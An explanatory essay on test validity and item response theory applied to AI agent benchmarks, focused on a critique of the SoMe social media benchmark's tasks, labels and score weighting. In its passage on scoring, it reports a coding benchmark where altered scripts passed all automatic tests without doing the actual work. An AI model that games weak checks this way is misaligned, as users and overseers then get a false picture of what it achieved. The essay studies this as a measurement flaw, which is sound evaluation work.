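# Testing Social Media Agents by the Standards of Psychometrics: Validity, Task Difficulty and the Differences Between AI Agents and Human Test Takers

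## Social media agents, test validity and item response theory

A social media agent is a large language model together with a program that connects it to posts, user profiles and other data from platforms such as X, Reddit or Weibo. On its own, the model only generates text from text. The program, called the scaffold, passes the user's request to the model, runs the searches specified in the model's output, feeds back the results, retries failed steps and selects a final answer. Developers build such agents to detect events as they unfold, judge whether a claim is misinformation and predict how users will react to a post.

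Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each scored task or question is called an item. SoMe, the main example here, is a benchmark for social media agents.

A benchmark is a kind of test, and psychologists have been testing unseen qualities in people for more than a century. Psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, grew out of that work. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarking with psychometrics and found mostly superficial similarities. Both add up scores over items, but psychometricians try to show what a score measures, while benchmark builders mostly want to rank models and often don't define the ability they are testing. Validity theory and item response theory (IRT), two parts of psychometrics, are relevant to this difference. Validity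 theory concerns the conclusions that a score can support. IRT is a family of statistical models that place the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale.

### An agent at work

Suppose a user asks an agent about a viral post claiming that a storm has contaminated a city's tap water. The scaffold gives the model the question and a list of tools. The model first requests a search of recent posts for the city's name and the word "water". The scaffold runs the search and returns forty posts, most of them copies of one screenshot. The model next requests the profile of the account that first posted the screenshot. The account is two days old. The model then requests the water utility's own account, where a notice from that morning gives normal test results. It outputs "false" and a one-sentence explanation. The benchmark's scoring program compares "false" with a stored label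 and records a 1 because they match.

An agent can score 1 on an item for quite different reasons. It may have found and used the evidence, as it did here. But the rumour and its debunking may also have been in the model's training data, or the agent may answer "false" to nearly every rumour, which scores well in a collection where most rumours are false. Because there are only two possible answers, random guessing would also be right half the time. A 0 is just as ambiguous, since it can result from a poor reading of the evidence or from a misplaced bracket in a search request. It is therefore unclear what a score of 70% over a few hundred such items shows about the agent.

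### Validity: from correlation to interpretation

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers in roughly the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed statistical property of a test and judged it by whether the test's scores correlated with some other measure. J. P. Guilford put this view bluntly in 1946, in a statement cited in the textbook chapter *Validity*, when he said that a test is valid for whatever it correlates with.

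This works well enough when there is an outside measure, called a criterion, that everyone trusts. An employer who cares only about factory output can correlate output with test scores and stop there. But nobody has a trusted outside measure of anxiety, or of skill at understanding social media users. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test publishers should establish before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained its main innovation, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They distinguished four kinds of validation. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity is how well they match one measured at about the same time. Content validity depends on whether the items fairly sample a universe of tasks that the tester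 has defined. Construct validity is needed when neither a criterion nor a universe of tasks adequately defines the quality being tested.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. They proposed testing claims about a construct by placing it in a nomological network, a set of laws that relate constructs to one another and, at some points, to observable things. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to use X for predicting sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the scores could instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale,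 but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, and this last result does not fit the ambition explanation. No single correlation establishes that X measures proneness to anxiety. If a predicted correlation does not appear, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory of anxiety.

The method sometimes yields rough bounds on how much of a test's reliable variation reflects the trait it is meant to measure. For example, a creativity test might rest on a theory that creativity is independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creative solutions, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. That share would then be between 36% and 84%, and reporting this wide range is more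 honest than just calling the test valid.

Cronbach and Meehl also discussed a problem with tests of "empathy" that could affect tests of social media agents. A judge observed a person briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire, and accurate predictions counted as empathy. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so they were not evidence of skill at reading a particular person's cues. An agent tested on predicting how a given user will react to a post could likewise score well by knowing what most users do.

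Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) objected to the division of validity into types because it encouraged testers to treat the types as substitutes for one another. On Messick's unified view, all evidence, including evidence about content and criteria, bears on what a score means and whether that meaning justifies the action someone takes on it. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation of the score, not of the test itself. The same 70% might well support the claim that this agent labels rumours from this archive correctly more often than that one, but give almost no support to the claim that a platform can let this agent label next month's rumours unsupervised.

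Messick named two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong, and both come up in nearly every argument about benchmarks. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits important parts of the construct, as a test of social media skill would if it contained only rumours about storms. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, heavy reading demands can lower a science score, and a passage that some pupils already know well can raise their scores on a reading test.

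What counts as irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick pointed out that skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, the misplaced bracket contaminates a measure of how well a model understands rumours, but the failed search should lower the score if a platform is looking to buy a working product. If benchmark builders don't say which of these they are measuring, it is unclear whether such errors should count.

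### Kane's chain of inferences

Between 1992 and 2013, Michael Kane developed the unified view into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference between a performance and the decision based on it, along with the assumptions behind each inference, and then checks them. The scoring inference goes from what the test taker produced to the recorded score. Generalization goes from the score on these items to the expected score on all items of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from that expected score to performance outside the test, such as on a live platform. The last inference leads to a decision, such as letting an agent label posts without human review.

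Scoring is often a less secure link than it appears. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies Messick's and Kane's ideas to benchmarks for agents, including APEX-SWE, which tests software engineering. One task calls for a script that uploads a table of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's rows with the original table. Three altered scripts passed all six tests, and a single added check caught all three. The researchers read the test code of the 25 public tasks of that type and found 13 in which an agent could alter established data and still pass. A perfect score on such a task is evidence that the agent delivered a file, but is not enough to conclude that it did the work.

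Later steps in the chain require a different kind of evidence. If the items are independent draws from the kind of task in question, an agent that scores 70% on 200 items has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, and the same score on 400 items would have a standard error of 2.3. The additional items therefore strengthen the evidence for generalization. Another 200 items from the same archive would not support extrapolation, because next month's rumours may not resemble the archive. Evidence for extrapolation requires comparing test scores with outcomes on the platform.

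One weakness of Kane's approach is that a tester can check every listed assumption and still miss one that nobody wrote down. Messick found such an omission in Kane's own example, a placement test that sends students to remedial algebra or to calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but none concerned the use of a total score to summarize a student's skills. In a total, strength in one algebra skill can make up for weakness in another, even though students may need all of them. Averaging an agent's scores on event detection, misinformation and user prediction also lets strong results on one task make up for weak results on another.

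### Five sources of evidence

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014, and as NCME's *Testing Standards* notes, the three bodies announced its open-access release in March 2021. The committee that wrote it followed Messick in locating validity in the interpretation of scores for a stated use. It also dropped "content validity" and "predictive validity" as names for separate kinds of validity, though both remain handy shorthand for evidence about coverage and about forecasting. In their place stand five sources of evidence:

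- Test content. Do the items represent the work that the score is supposed to cover? Usually experts define the domain, sort the items into its parts and look for gaps.
- Response processes. Do test takers reach their answers in the way that the interpretation assumes? A pupil who applies a memorised recipe to a reasoning problem does not. The same heading covers graders, who may reward something other than the stated criteria, and so it applies to judge models, the language models that grade other models' answers.
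- Internal structure. Do the relations among items fit the theory? If the score stands for one ability, the items should hang together, and no item should be harder for one group than for another group of equal ability.
- Relations to other variables. Scores should go along with other measures of the same construct, diverge from measures of different constructs and, where the use calls for it, predict a later outcome.
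- Consequences. Does the use of the test bring the benefits that its developers promise, and do any harms trace back to a fault in the measurement?

Consequences are the contested item on the list. Like Messick before it, the committee held that a bad outcome counts against validity only when it is caused by underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. If fewer applicants from one group pass an employment test because they lack a skill the job needs, the result may trouble policy makers, but it doesn't make the interpretation of the scores invalid. The interpretation is unsound if they fail because the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs very little.

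Not every claim needs all five kinds of evidence. A claim that scores predict a moderator's decisions does not require proof that the items cover all of social media, and the reverse is also true. But strong evidence for one claim does not support a different one. Evidence about response processes is unusually easy to collect for agents, because the scaffold can store every search and every result. These logs show which posts the model retrieved, but not whether its answer depended on them.

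### Borsboom's objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this literature had lost sight of its subject. They offered a much shorter definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and moves the mercury, regardless of whether anyone acts wisely on the reading. On this view, validation research should study how the attribute produces the responses, and correlations with other attributes are irrelevant.

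The objection is especially strong when scores on different tasks all correlate with one another. If newer and larger models do better at most tasks, then arithmetic scores will correlate with rumour-judging scores across models, and a tester who relies on correlations alone could mistake an arithmetic test for a measure of social media skill. Cronbach and Meehl would reply, correctly, that a proper network also predicts where correlations should be absent. But such predictions are hard to find when the test takers differ mainly in overall ability.

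Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal definition of validity is too demanding for language models. Reasoning in people can plausibly be linked to mechanisms in the brain, but it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond producing a pattern of outputs. Researchers who study the internals of models have found components tied to narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben sees no comparable finding for anything as broad as reasoning. Redefining the ability as the behaviour itself does not solve the problem, because behaviour on one task does not cause behaviour on another. Freiesleben would return to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks, partly because running another benchmark on the same model is easy, whereas psychologists can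 rarely give the same people dozens of tests. A drawback is that the first networks for models would come from theories of human ability, and Freiesleben concedes that the right network for models may look different.

A modest part of the causal demand still holds. A tester can edit the water utility's notice so that it reports contamination, leave the rest of the archive unchanged, rerun the agent, and score its answer against the new correct label. If the answer stays "false", the notice did not produce the original score of 1. The experiment separates two explanations of the score that a correlation could fail to distinguish, though it does not establish what exists inside the model.

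Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argued, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that models of an unobserved ability make consistent sense only if we assume the ability is real. They added that the usual models describe differences between people and do not carry over to individuals. Even if one number captured most of the differences among fifty agents, it would not follow that any single agent contains one faculty of social media skill.

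### Item response theory

An average treats all items alike. An agent that scores 70% on easy items and another that scores 50% on hard ones may be equally able, but their averages would not show it. IRT tries to separate the ability of the test taker from the difficulty of the items. It starts with a response matrix, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, describes as a table with a row for each test taker, a column for each item and, in the simplest case, a 1 or a 0 in each cell. An IRT model gives the probability of a 1 in each cell.

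The simplest such model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It needs one number for the test taker, the ability θ, and one for the item, the difficulty b:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}$$

The probability of success, P, depends only on the difference between the test taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, P is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Ability here means only a position on this scale.

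Real items also differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test takers, and on some of them a test taker with no skill can still succeed. A second item parameter, the discrimination a, sets the steepness of the curve. A third, c, sets a floor under it:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

With a = 1 and c = 0, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Suppose an agent with θ = 1 answers an easy item with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2. On the easy item the exponent is −1 and P = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. On the hard item the exponent is +1 and P = 1/(1 + 2.718) = 0.27. If both are true-or-false questions with c = 0.5, guessing alone gives a probability of 0.5 and skill can add at most another 0.5. P then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.865 on the easy item and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.635 on the hard one.

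| Item | No guessing (c = 0) | True or false (c = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, b = 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Hard, b = 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Gap between the items | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The agent's expected average has risen from 50% to 75%, although the agent has not changed. Ignoring the floor would also inflate the estimate of its ability. Applied to a success rate of 0.63 on items like the hard one, the plain Rasch formula would give θ = 2.55. For items like the easy one, it would give 1.86. The two estimates differ, and both are well above the true value of 1.

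Discrimination, a, also affects the agent's chances. With a = 2 and no guessing, they move apart to 0.88 and 0.12; with a = 0.5, they move closer together, to 0.62 and 0.38. When items differ in a, which of two items is harder may depend on the test taker's ability, θ. Compare an item with a = 1 and b = 0 to one with a = 2 and b = 0.5. At θ = 0, the chances are 0.50 and 0.27, so the second item is harder. At θ = 2, they are 0.88 and 0.95, so the first is harder.

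Analysts estimate a, b and c from the answers of many test takers, a step called calibration. The results can be interpreted as intended only if three assumptions hold.

The model gives each test taker a single θ, so one dimension must account for the differences among them. If judging rumours and predicting reactions are separate skills, a single θ will misrepresent agents that are good at only one of them. The wider evidence on language models is mixed. Ye and colleagues describe two analyses of benchmark scores that each found one general factor, and another analysis that found three.

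Local independence means that, for test takers of a given ability, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. The chance that the example agent gets both items right without guessing is then 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Items that share material tend to break this assumption. With 100 items, each as informative about the agent as the two in the example, the Rasch model estimates its ability with a standard error of 0.23. If the 100 items are really five questions on each of 20 rumours, and an agent that misreads a rumour fails all five, the test provides only as much information as 20 items. The standard error is then 0.50, but the software will still report 0.23.

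Finally, an item's parameters must not depend on who takes it. This property, called invariance, lets analysts compare test takers who answered different items. Testers look for violations, known as differential item functioning, by comparing groups. Agents complicate this because many of their tasks unfold over several steps, and the Stanford AIMS Lab observes that the difficulty of an interactive task can depend on the agent's own earlier actions. If an agent's first search happens to include the utility's name, the rest of the tap-water item is much easier for it than for an agent that starts with the screenshot.

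### What human testing takes for granted

The mathematics of these models does not require test takers to be human. But using the models depends on four things that human testing normally provides, and each is in doubt for agent benchmarks.

Calibrating a test requires many test takers, and a school system has thousands of pupils. Benchmark data, by contrast, tend to include many items but few test takers. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, the matrix for WebArena, a web navigation benchmark, has 14 rows for test takers and 812 columns for items. Ye and colleagues note that a benchmark can be run on a single model, which is enough to calculate an average score but not to estimate item difficulty.

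Human test takers who sit apart also make their mistakes independently, even when they have equal ability, so each adds a full row of information. Two releases of one model, or one model in two scaffolds, may well fail on the same items for the same reason. There is even some doubt about what counts as the test taker. The Stanford AIMS Lab counts the combination of model and scaffold, because the scaffold's contribution to the score ends up in the estimate of ability. Habits shared across models also distort estimates of item difficulty. The floor c in the formula is a fixed chance of success on an item, as though unskilled test takers guessed afresh each time. A model that always outputs "false" succeeds on every false rumour and fails on every true one, so ten models with that habit would make the true rumours look very difficult.

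Human test takers also come from a population that someone can describe, which gives their scores a reference point. The IRT scale has no natural zero, since adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities the same. Analysts commonly set the average of the calibration group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If that group is a sample of eighth-graders in one country, θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average eighth-grader there. The agents on a leaderboard are whichever ones their developers chose to submit, so θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of those particular agents, and the ability it represents changes when the set of agents changes.

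The last of the four is that human test takers have seen few of the items before. Publishers keep examinations secret, and testers have long worried about coaching. Cronbach and Meehl adopted a sensible rule from Harold Gulliksen that a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves schoolwork along with the score, but little if coaching improves only the score. Language models have a similar problem when test items appear in their training data, which is called contamination. A pupil who has sat the same paper before may remember a handful of questions, whereas a model trained on a large scrape of the web may have processed the rumour used as a test item, the replies to it and the fact-check from which the benchmark's builders took the label.

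## What the SoMe benchmark asks agents to do, and what it leaves out

A reader can judge a test's content validity before any agent has taken it, but needs the items, a record of how they were made and a description of the work they are supposed to represent. For SoMe, the items and the record are available in some detail, but the description of the work is mostly missing.

*SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 17,869 questions in eight tasks. Agents answer them by searching a database of 9,164,284 posts, 6,591 user profiles and 25,686 reports from outside websites. The benchmark appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

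### An archive and eight tools

The posts come from 32 platforms and are mostly in English and Chinese. Xue and colleagues bought some from a data company, crawled others from top influencers on Weibo and the users in their social networks, and took the fact-checking material from public datasets. Agents receive all of it as text, so AI models wrote captions and transcripts for posts with pictures, video or speech.

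An agent has eight tools for working with this archive. Three search for posts by place and time, by topic or by user. Two retrieve the posts or outside reports closest in meaning to a phrase. Two group posts into clusters and summarize the clusters, and the last displays saved results. For example, one query asks for the events in Beijing that people discussed between 7 and 8 a.m. on 6 May 2025. A search for that place and hour saves 297 posts in a folder. Many such posts mention a city without reporting anything that happened there, so the agent is supposed to cluster them, summarize the clusters and pick out the real events.

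None of the eight tools in SoMe can write to a platform, so an agent can't publish a post, answer a comment, hide a reply or report an account. Adding more questions to the benchmark wouldn't remove this limit.

| Task | Queries | Agent's answer | Source of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time event detection | 568 | Events in one place and hour | Automatic clusters of posts, with summaries that people corrected |
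| Streaming event summarization | 154 | Summary of an event | A model with web search, under human review |
| Misinformation detection | 1,451 | One of six truth ratings | Fact-checking websites |
| User behaviour prediction | 3,000 | Yes or no | Recorded likes, reposts and comments |
| User emotion analysis | 2,696 | One of six emotions | A model's labels for real comments, with human checks |
| User comment simulation | 4,000 | Yes or no | Recorded author of the comment |
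| Media content recommendation | 4,000 | Yes or no | Recorded interactions |
| Social media question-answering | 2,000 | Short answer | A model's answers, with human checks and edits |

### Events, summaries and questions about posts

For event detection, Xue and colleagues chose three locations and divided ten days into 240 one-hour periods for each. A program clustered each day's posts, dropped clusters that weren't about an event and summarized the rest. Annotators checked every summary against its source posts, corrected errors and removed invalid summaries. The team then matched the remaining summaries to the queries by place and time. The procedure has no step for adding events that the program missed.

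Three locations with 240 hours each would make 720 queries. The team deleted those without any events, typically from late at night, so each of the remaining 568 has at least one event to find. A newsroom that ran such an agent around the clock would want to know how often it reports an event when there was none, and the 152 deleted queries could have tested this.

The sample is also narrower than the number 568 suggests. The queries cover many hours but only 30 combinations of place and day, so an event that people discuss all morning can be part of the answer to several queries. Two of the published examples concern Beijing and Jiangxi, a province in southern China. Three places give little information about how much places differ, and therefore about whether an agent that does well on such queries could follow events in Lagos or São Paulo.

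The summarization task started with 200 topics that trended between 25 November 2024 and 2 January 2025. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reference summary using web search. Reviewers pointed out mistakes and had the model regenerate the text, sometimes over several rounds, and 154 topics remained. The agents taking the test have no web search, so if a reference summary contains a detail that was on news sites but in none of the stored posts, an agent can lose credit for leaving out a fact it could not have found.

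The question-answering items went through a stricter selection. GPT-4o generated about 33,000 pairs of questions and answers from the stored posts and profiles. Reviewers removed pairs with wrong answers, vague questions, or questions that an agent could answer without searching. They edited the rest, and the team kept 1,000 questions about topics and 1,000 about users. The rule about searching is sensible, because a question that a model can answer from memory is a poor test of how well it uses an archive.

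### Old political statements as tweets

All the claims in the misinformation task come from two public 2022 datasets, LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, which Xue and colleagues merged. The datasets pair claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes with news reports about those claims. The task has 1,451 queries, the same number as the two datasets' test sets combined (1,251 in LIAR-RAW and 200 in RAWFC).

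LIAR-RAW extends an older collection from Wang (2017), *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, which contains 12,836 short statements rated by PolitiFact's editors, most of them from 2007 to 2016. The statements are about American politics, and about three quarters come from speakers affiliated with the Democratic or Republican party. SoMe's query template presents each statement as a tweet. Some are tweets, but others come from Facebook posts, news releases, campaign speeches, debates and television interviews. In one of Wang's examples, Nancy Pelosi promises on *Meet the Press* that everybody will have lower rates under the health care law.

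These items test whether an agent can weigh evidence about a claim, but they are a poor sample of the misinformation platforms face now, such as doctored screenshots and hours-old rumours. The Snopes claims range more widely (one is that the snakehead fish can survive on land), but they make up only 14% of the task. All of this material has been public for years, so models may well have seen it in training.

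Merging the datasets created a problem with the labels too. Agents in SoMe must choose one of six ratings, from "pants-fire" to "true", but RAWFC has only three because its creators counted "mostly true" as "true" and "mostly false" as "false". If Snopes rated a claim "mostly true" and an agent gives the same rating, the agent gets no credit because the stored label is "true", unless the labels changed during the merger. SoMe's account of the merger mentions no such change.

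The old datasets do have strengths. Wang checked a random sample of PolitiFact's analyses and mostly agreed with the verdicts. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. The news reports in the 2022 datasets also exclude fact-checking sites' own articles and anything published after the fact-check, so an agent has to reach a verdict from ordinary coverage, as it would with a new rumour.

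### Predicting what users do

The four remaining tasks are about individual users and account for 13,696 queries, 77% of the benchmark. In behaviour prediction, the agent must predict whether a given user will like, repost or comment on a given post, with 1,000 queries for each action. In content recommendation, it must judge whether a user is interested in a post. The "yes" items in both tasks come from recorded interactions. For the "no" items, Xue and colleagues picked random posts that the same user had not interacted with or, in behaviour prediction, had not liked, reposted or commented on, depending on the query.

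A user may not like a post because they found it dull, or may read it with interest and scroll on without liking it. Probably most often, the post never appeared on the user's screen. SoMe labels all these cases "no", which confuses lack of interest with lack of exposure. An agent therefore loses credit when it correctly judges that a user would have enjoyed a post they never saw.

Random selection also makes many of the "no" items too easy. In one example from SoMe's instructions for extracting answers, a user posts mainly about the singer and actor Jackson Yee. The post in question celebrates a Chinese radio telescope, and the sample answer is that the user may not be interested. An agent can reach that answer by matching topics. A platform has the harder task of predicting which of several posts about Jackson Yee this fan will repost.

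Better "no" items would come from posts that the platform showed the user and the user passed over. Platforms keep these records but rarely share them, so researchers building a public benchmark may not have access to them. They could approximate such items by choosing unliked posts from accounts the user follows, on the same topic and from the same day.

In comment simulation, the agent receives a post, a comment and a user, and answers whether that user wrote the comment. This task has better "no" items because, for each real comment, the team took another from a different user under the same post. Both comments usually have the same subject, so the agent must rely on the user's style and habits. This is a reasonable test of recognizing authors, but it doesn't test whether the agent can write a comment that a given person would plausibly write. An agent might be good at only one of these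 skills.

In emotion analysis, the agent predicts a user's emotional response to a post from the user's profile and earlier posts. The answer key is based on the comment the user actually left. GPT-4o labelled each comment three times, the majority label was kept, and people corrected the results. The final set has 800 positive items and 800 emotionless ones, but only 184 angry and 25 fearful ones. Twenty-five items are too few to show whether an agent can predict fear. The task also covers only people who chose to comment, and they may have felt more strongly than the majority who read without commenting.

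The choice of users matters for all four tasks. The crawl started from top Weibo influencers, and the users' interests lean toward entertainment as a result. The four largest of the 33 interest categories are show business, celebrities, film and television, and music, which together make up 43.7%. Xue and colleagues argue that the interests are highly diverse because the largest category, show business, accounts for only 12.2%, but dividing entertainment into finer categories makes the largest one smaller without adding any other kind of user. Language also varies with the task, since the misinformation items are in English while the user data come largely from Weibo. A model with weak Chinese could therefore appear to be bad at understanding people.

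### How a test developer would begin

Designers of professional exams work in a different order. *Credentialing checklist*, a guide to such exams, lists the phases of test development in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Developers first set out the test's purpose and the scope of what it will measure, then draw up the specifications, and only after that write and try out items.

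Xue and colleagues started from what they describe as the eight "most-considered" agentic tasks related to social media. That list reflects what researchers study, which depends on what data they can get. Likes are easy to download, and the recorded likes serve as the correct answers. A moderator's decision about a borderline threat is usually confidential, and two good moderators may disagree about it. A benchmark that takes its tasks from the research literature will tend to have the same gaps as that literature.

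Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, divide coverage into four parts: a definition of the domain, items that represent all of it, items that are each relevant to it, and a sound procedure for building the test. School tests usually take the definition from a curriculum, while licensing exams take it from a practice analysis, which is a study of what people in the job do.

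NABP, the association of pharmacy regulators, describes the most common way of carrying one out. Experts list the competencies the job requires, and survey respondents then rate how important, frequent and critical each task is to safe and effective practice. Frequency alone would be a poor guide, because a pharmacist may rarely see a dangerous drug interaction but must not miss it. The survey leads to a blueprint, which sets how much of the exam covers each competency. *A practical guide to test blueprinting (2019)* lists similar steps: identify the main areas of knowledge and skill, write specific objectives for each, choose an assessment method and decide how much emphasis each area gets.

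Once the items are written, outside experts compare them with the blueprint. They may sort items into content areas without knowing where the writers placed them, or rate how relevant each one is. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts and mention a rule of thumb that an item fits its objective if seven out of ten agree. They also warn that average ratings can hide disagreement. Experts on social media work would probably disagree a lot, since a marketing manager and a child-safety moderator have different ideas of what the work involves.

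SoMe employed ten professional annotators, the same number as this minimum, but they checked whether the answers were correct. Their work does not show whether anyone who works in social media needs an agent to answer these questions.

### A blueprint with empty cells

School tests often use a two-way blueprint, with subject matter on one side and the kind of thinking required on the other. A version for social media agents could list what the work is about in the rows and what the agent has to do in the columns. The table below sketches one such version, with SoMe's queries in the cells where they fit.

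| | Find and summarize | Judge or predict | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events and topics | 1,722 queries (event detection, summaries, half of question-answering) | Empty: will this story spread? | Empty: post an update, correct an earlier one |
| Claims | Empty: which new claims need checking? | 1,451 queries (misinformation) | Empty: reply with a correction, add a warning label |
| Individual users | 1,000 queries (half of question-answering) | 13,696 queries (behaviour, emotion, comments, recommendation) | Empty: answer a complaint, calm a hostile user |
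| Abuse and harmful requests | Empty: who is taking part in a harassment campaign? | Empty: does this post break the rules? | Empty: remove a post, refer a threat to a person, decline to write fake reviews |

Eight of the twelve cells are empty, including the whole column for acting and the whole row for abuse. A practice analysis might produce different rows or show that some of these cells hardly matter, but it would probably still find that a social media agent sometimes has to post or reply.

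Some of the gaps matter more because the missing abilities can't be inferred from the ones SoMe tests. An agent may correctly identify an angry customer and then send a reply that makes matters worse. Declining harmful requests is even further from anything in SoMe, where every query is a legitimate question that the agent should try to answer. An agent that would write fake reviews on request could get the same score as one that would refuse.

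Some of these cells are fairly easy to fill. *MM-SOC*, an earlier benchmark for models that process images as well as text, includes hate speech detection, which belongs in the cell for judging abuse. Filling the column for acting would take more work, because letting test agents post on a live platform would affect real people. A developer would instead need a copy of a platform with simulated users, or experts to rate draft replies.

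Xue and colleagues sorted their finished queries into 11 skills, including behaviour inference, event tracking and summarization. This usefully describes the items they ended up with, but a blueprint would have fixed the proportions in advance. A developer following one would have stopped writing items for a cell that already held 77% of them.

### Weights that nobody chose

SoMe's headline figure for each model is the unweighted average of its eight task scores, so each task counts for one eighth, whatever its size. The 154 summaries affect the average as much as the 4,000 recommendation queries, so one summary counts as much as about 26 queries.

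There is some reason to weight the tasks equally. An average over all queries would give the summaries less than 1% of the weight and the four user tasks 77%, simply because yes-or-no items are easy to generate from records of likes. But equal weights also imply a judgement about importance. They give half the total to predictions about individual users. A quarter of the total goes to behaviour prediction and content recommendation, where agents answer almost the same question and the correct answers come from the same kind of record.

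The choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A scores 60 on each of the four user tasks and 50 on each of the other four, while agent B scores 52 and 56. With equal weights, A leads by 55 to 54. A newsroom that cares mainly about events and misinformation might give the user tasks only 20% of the weight, and B would lead by 55.2 to 52. Which ranking is right depends on the job the agent is supposed to do. SoMe reports the eight scores separately, so readers can apply their own weights, but they can't weight work that SoMe doesn't score.

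### The case for breadth and realism

Xue and colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. Earlier evaluations of social media agents mostly covered a single task, such as misinformation or user behaviour. Two that did let agents act, BotSim and TrendSim, were simulations. BotSim modelled the behaviour of Reddit users, and TrendSim simulated reactions to trending topics with data from 1,000 Weibo users. In TrendSim, a language model judged whether the agents' behaviour was reasonable, with no record of what real people had done to compare it with. SoMe does not let agents act, but in exchange it can score their answers against a key. For behaviour prediction, comment authorship and recommendation, the keys come directly from records of what users did, although the "no" items may be flawed.

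The posts are also realistic. They contain spam, repetition and passing mentions, and an agent has to find a few relevant ones among hundreds or thousands. A benchmark that supplied five well-chosen posts would skip this search, which may be the hardest part of the job. SoMe also requires agents to use several tools in a workable order, as a deployed agent would.

The word "realistic" in SoMe's full title fits its archive much better than its tasks. An analyst might request something close to event detection. It is harder to think of who would need to know whether a given user wrote a given comment, although an investigator of fake accounts might.

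### SoMe beside 445 other benchmarks

Most of these weaknesses are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review doesn't cover SoMe, which came later. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. SoMe defines each of its tasks. It doesn't define the general ability that an average score across them would measure, or state which parts of social media work it excludes, although Bean and colleagues advise doing so.

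The review also examined how benchmark authors chose their items. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data were readily available, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. This is a problem because a reused dataset still reflects its original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. SoMe relies on convenience sampling in part, for its misinformation items, which reflect what PolitiFact's editors thought worth checking a decade or more ago.

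Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed for the benchmark. SoMe falls between these groups, and its most realistic task is event monitoring, while its least realistic is comment authorship. Its exact place is debatable because the reviewers often disagreed about such categories. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.52).

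Bean and colleagues also examined in detail GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They considered it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but asked for more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. SoMe's content likewise supports a narrow interpretation of its scores fairly well. They measure how accurately an agent answers questions about archived posts, old political claims and social media users, most of them on Weibo. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts would also have to test how well the agent posts and replies.

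## What SoMe's published scores measure

Xue and colleagues tested 13 language models on SoMe, all with the same eight tools. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest average over the eight tasks, 54.3 out of 100, just ahead of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at 54.0. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came last with 31.7. (This seems to be a slip, since its eight task scores average 31.0.)

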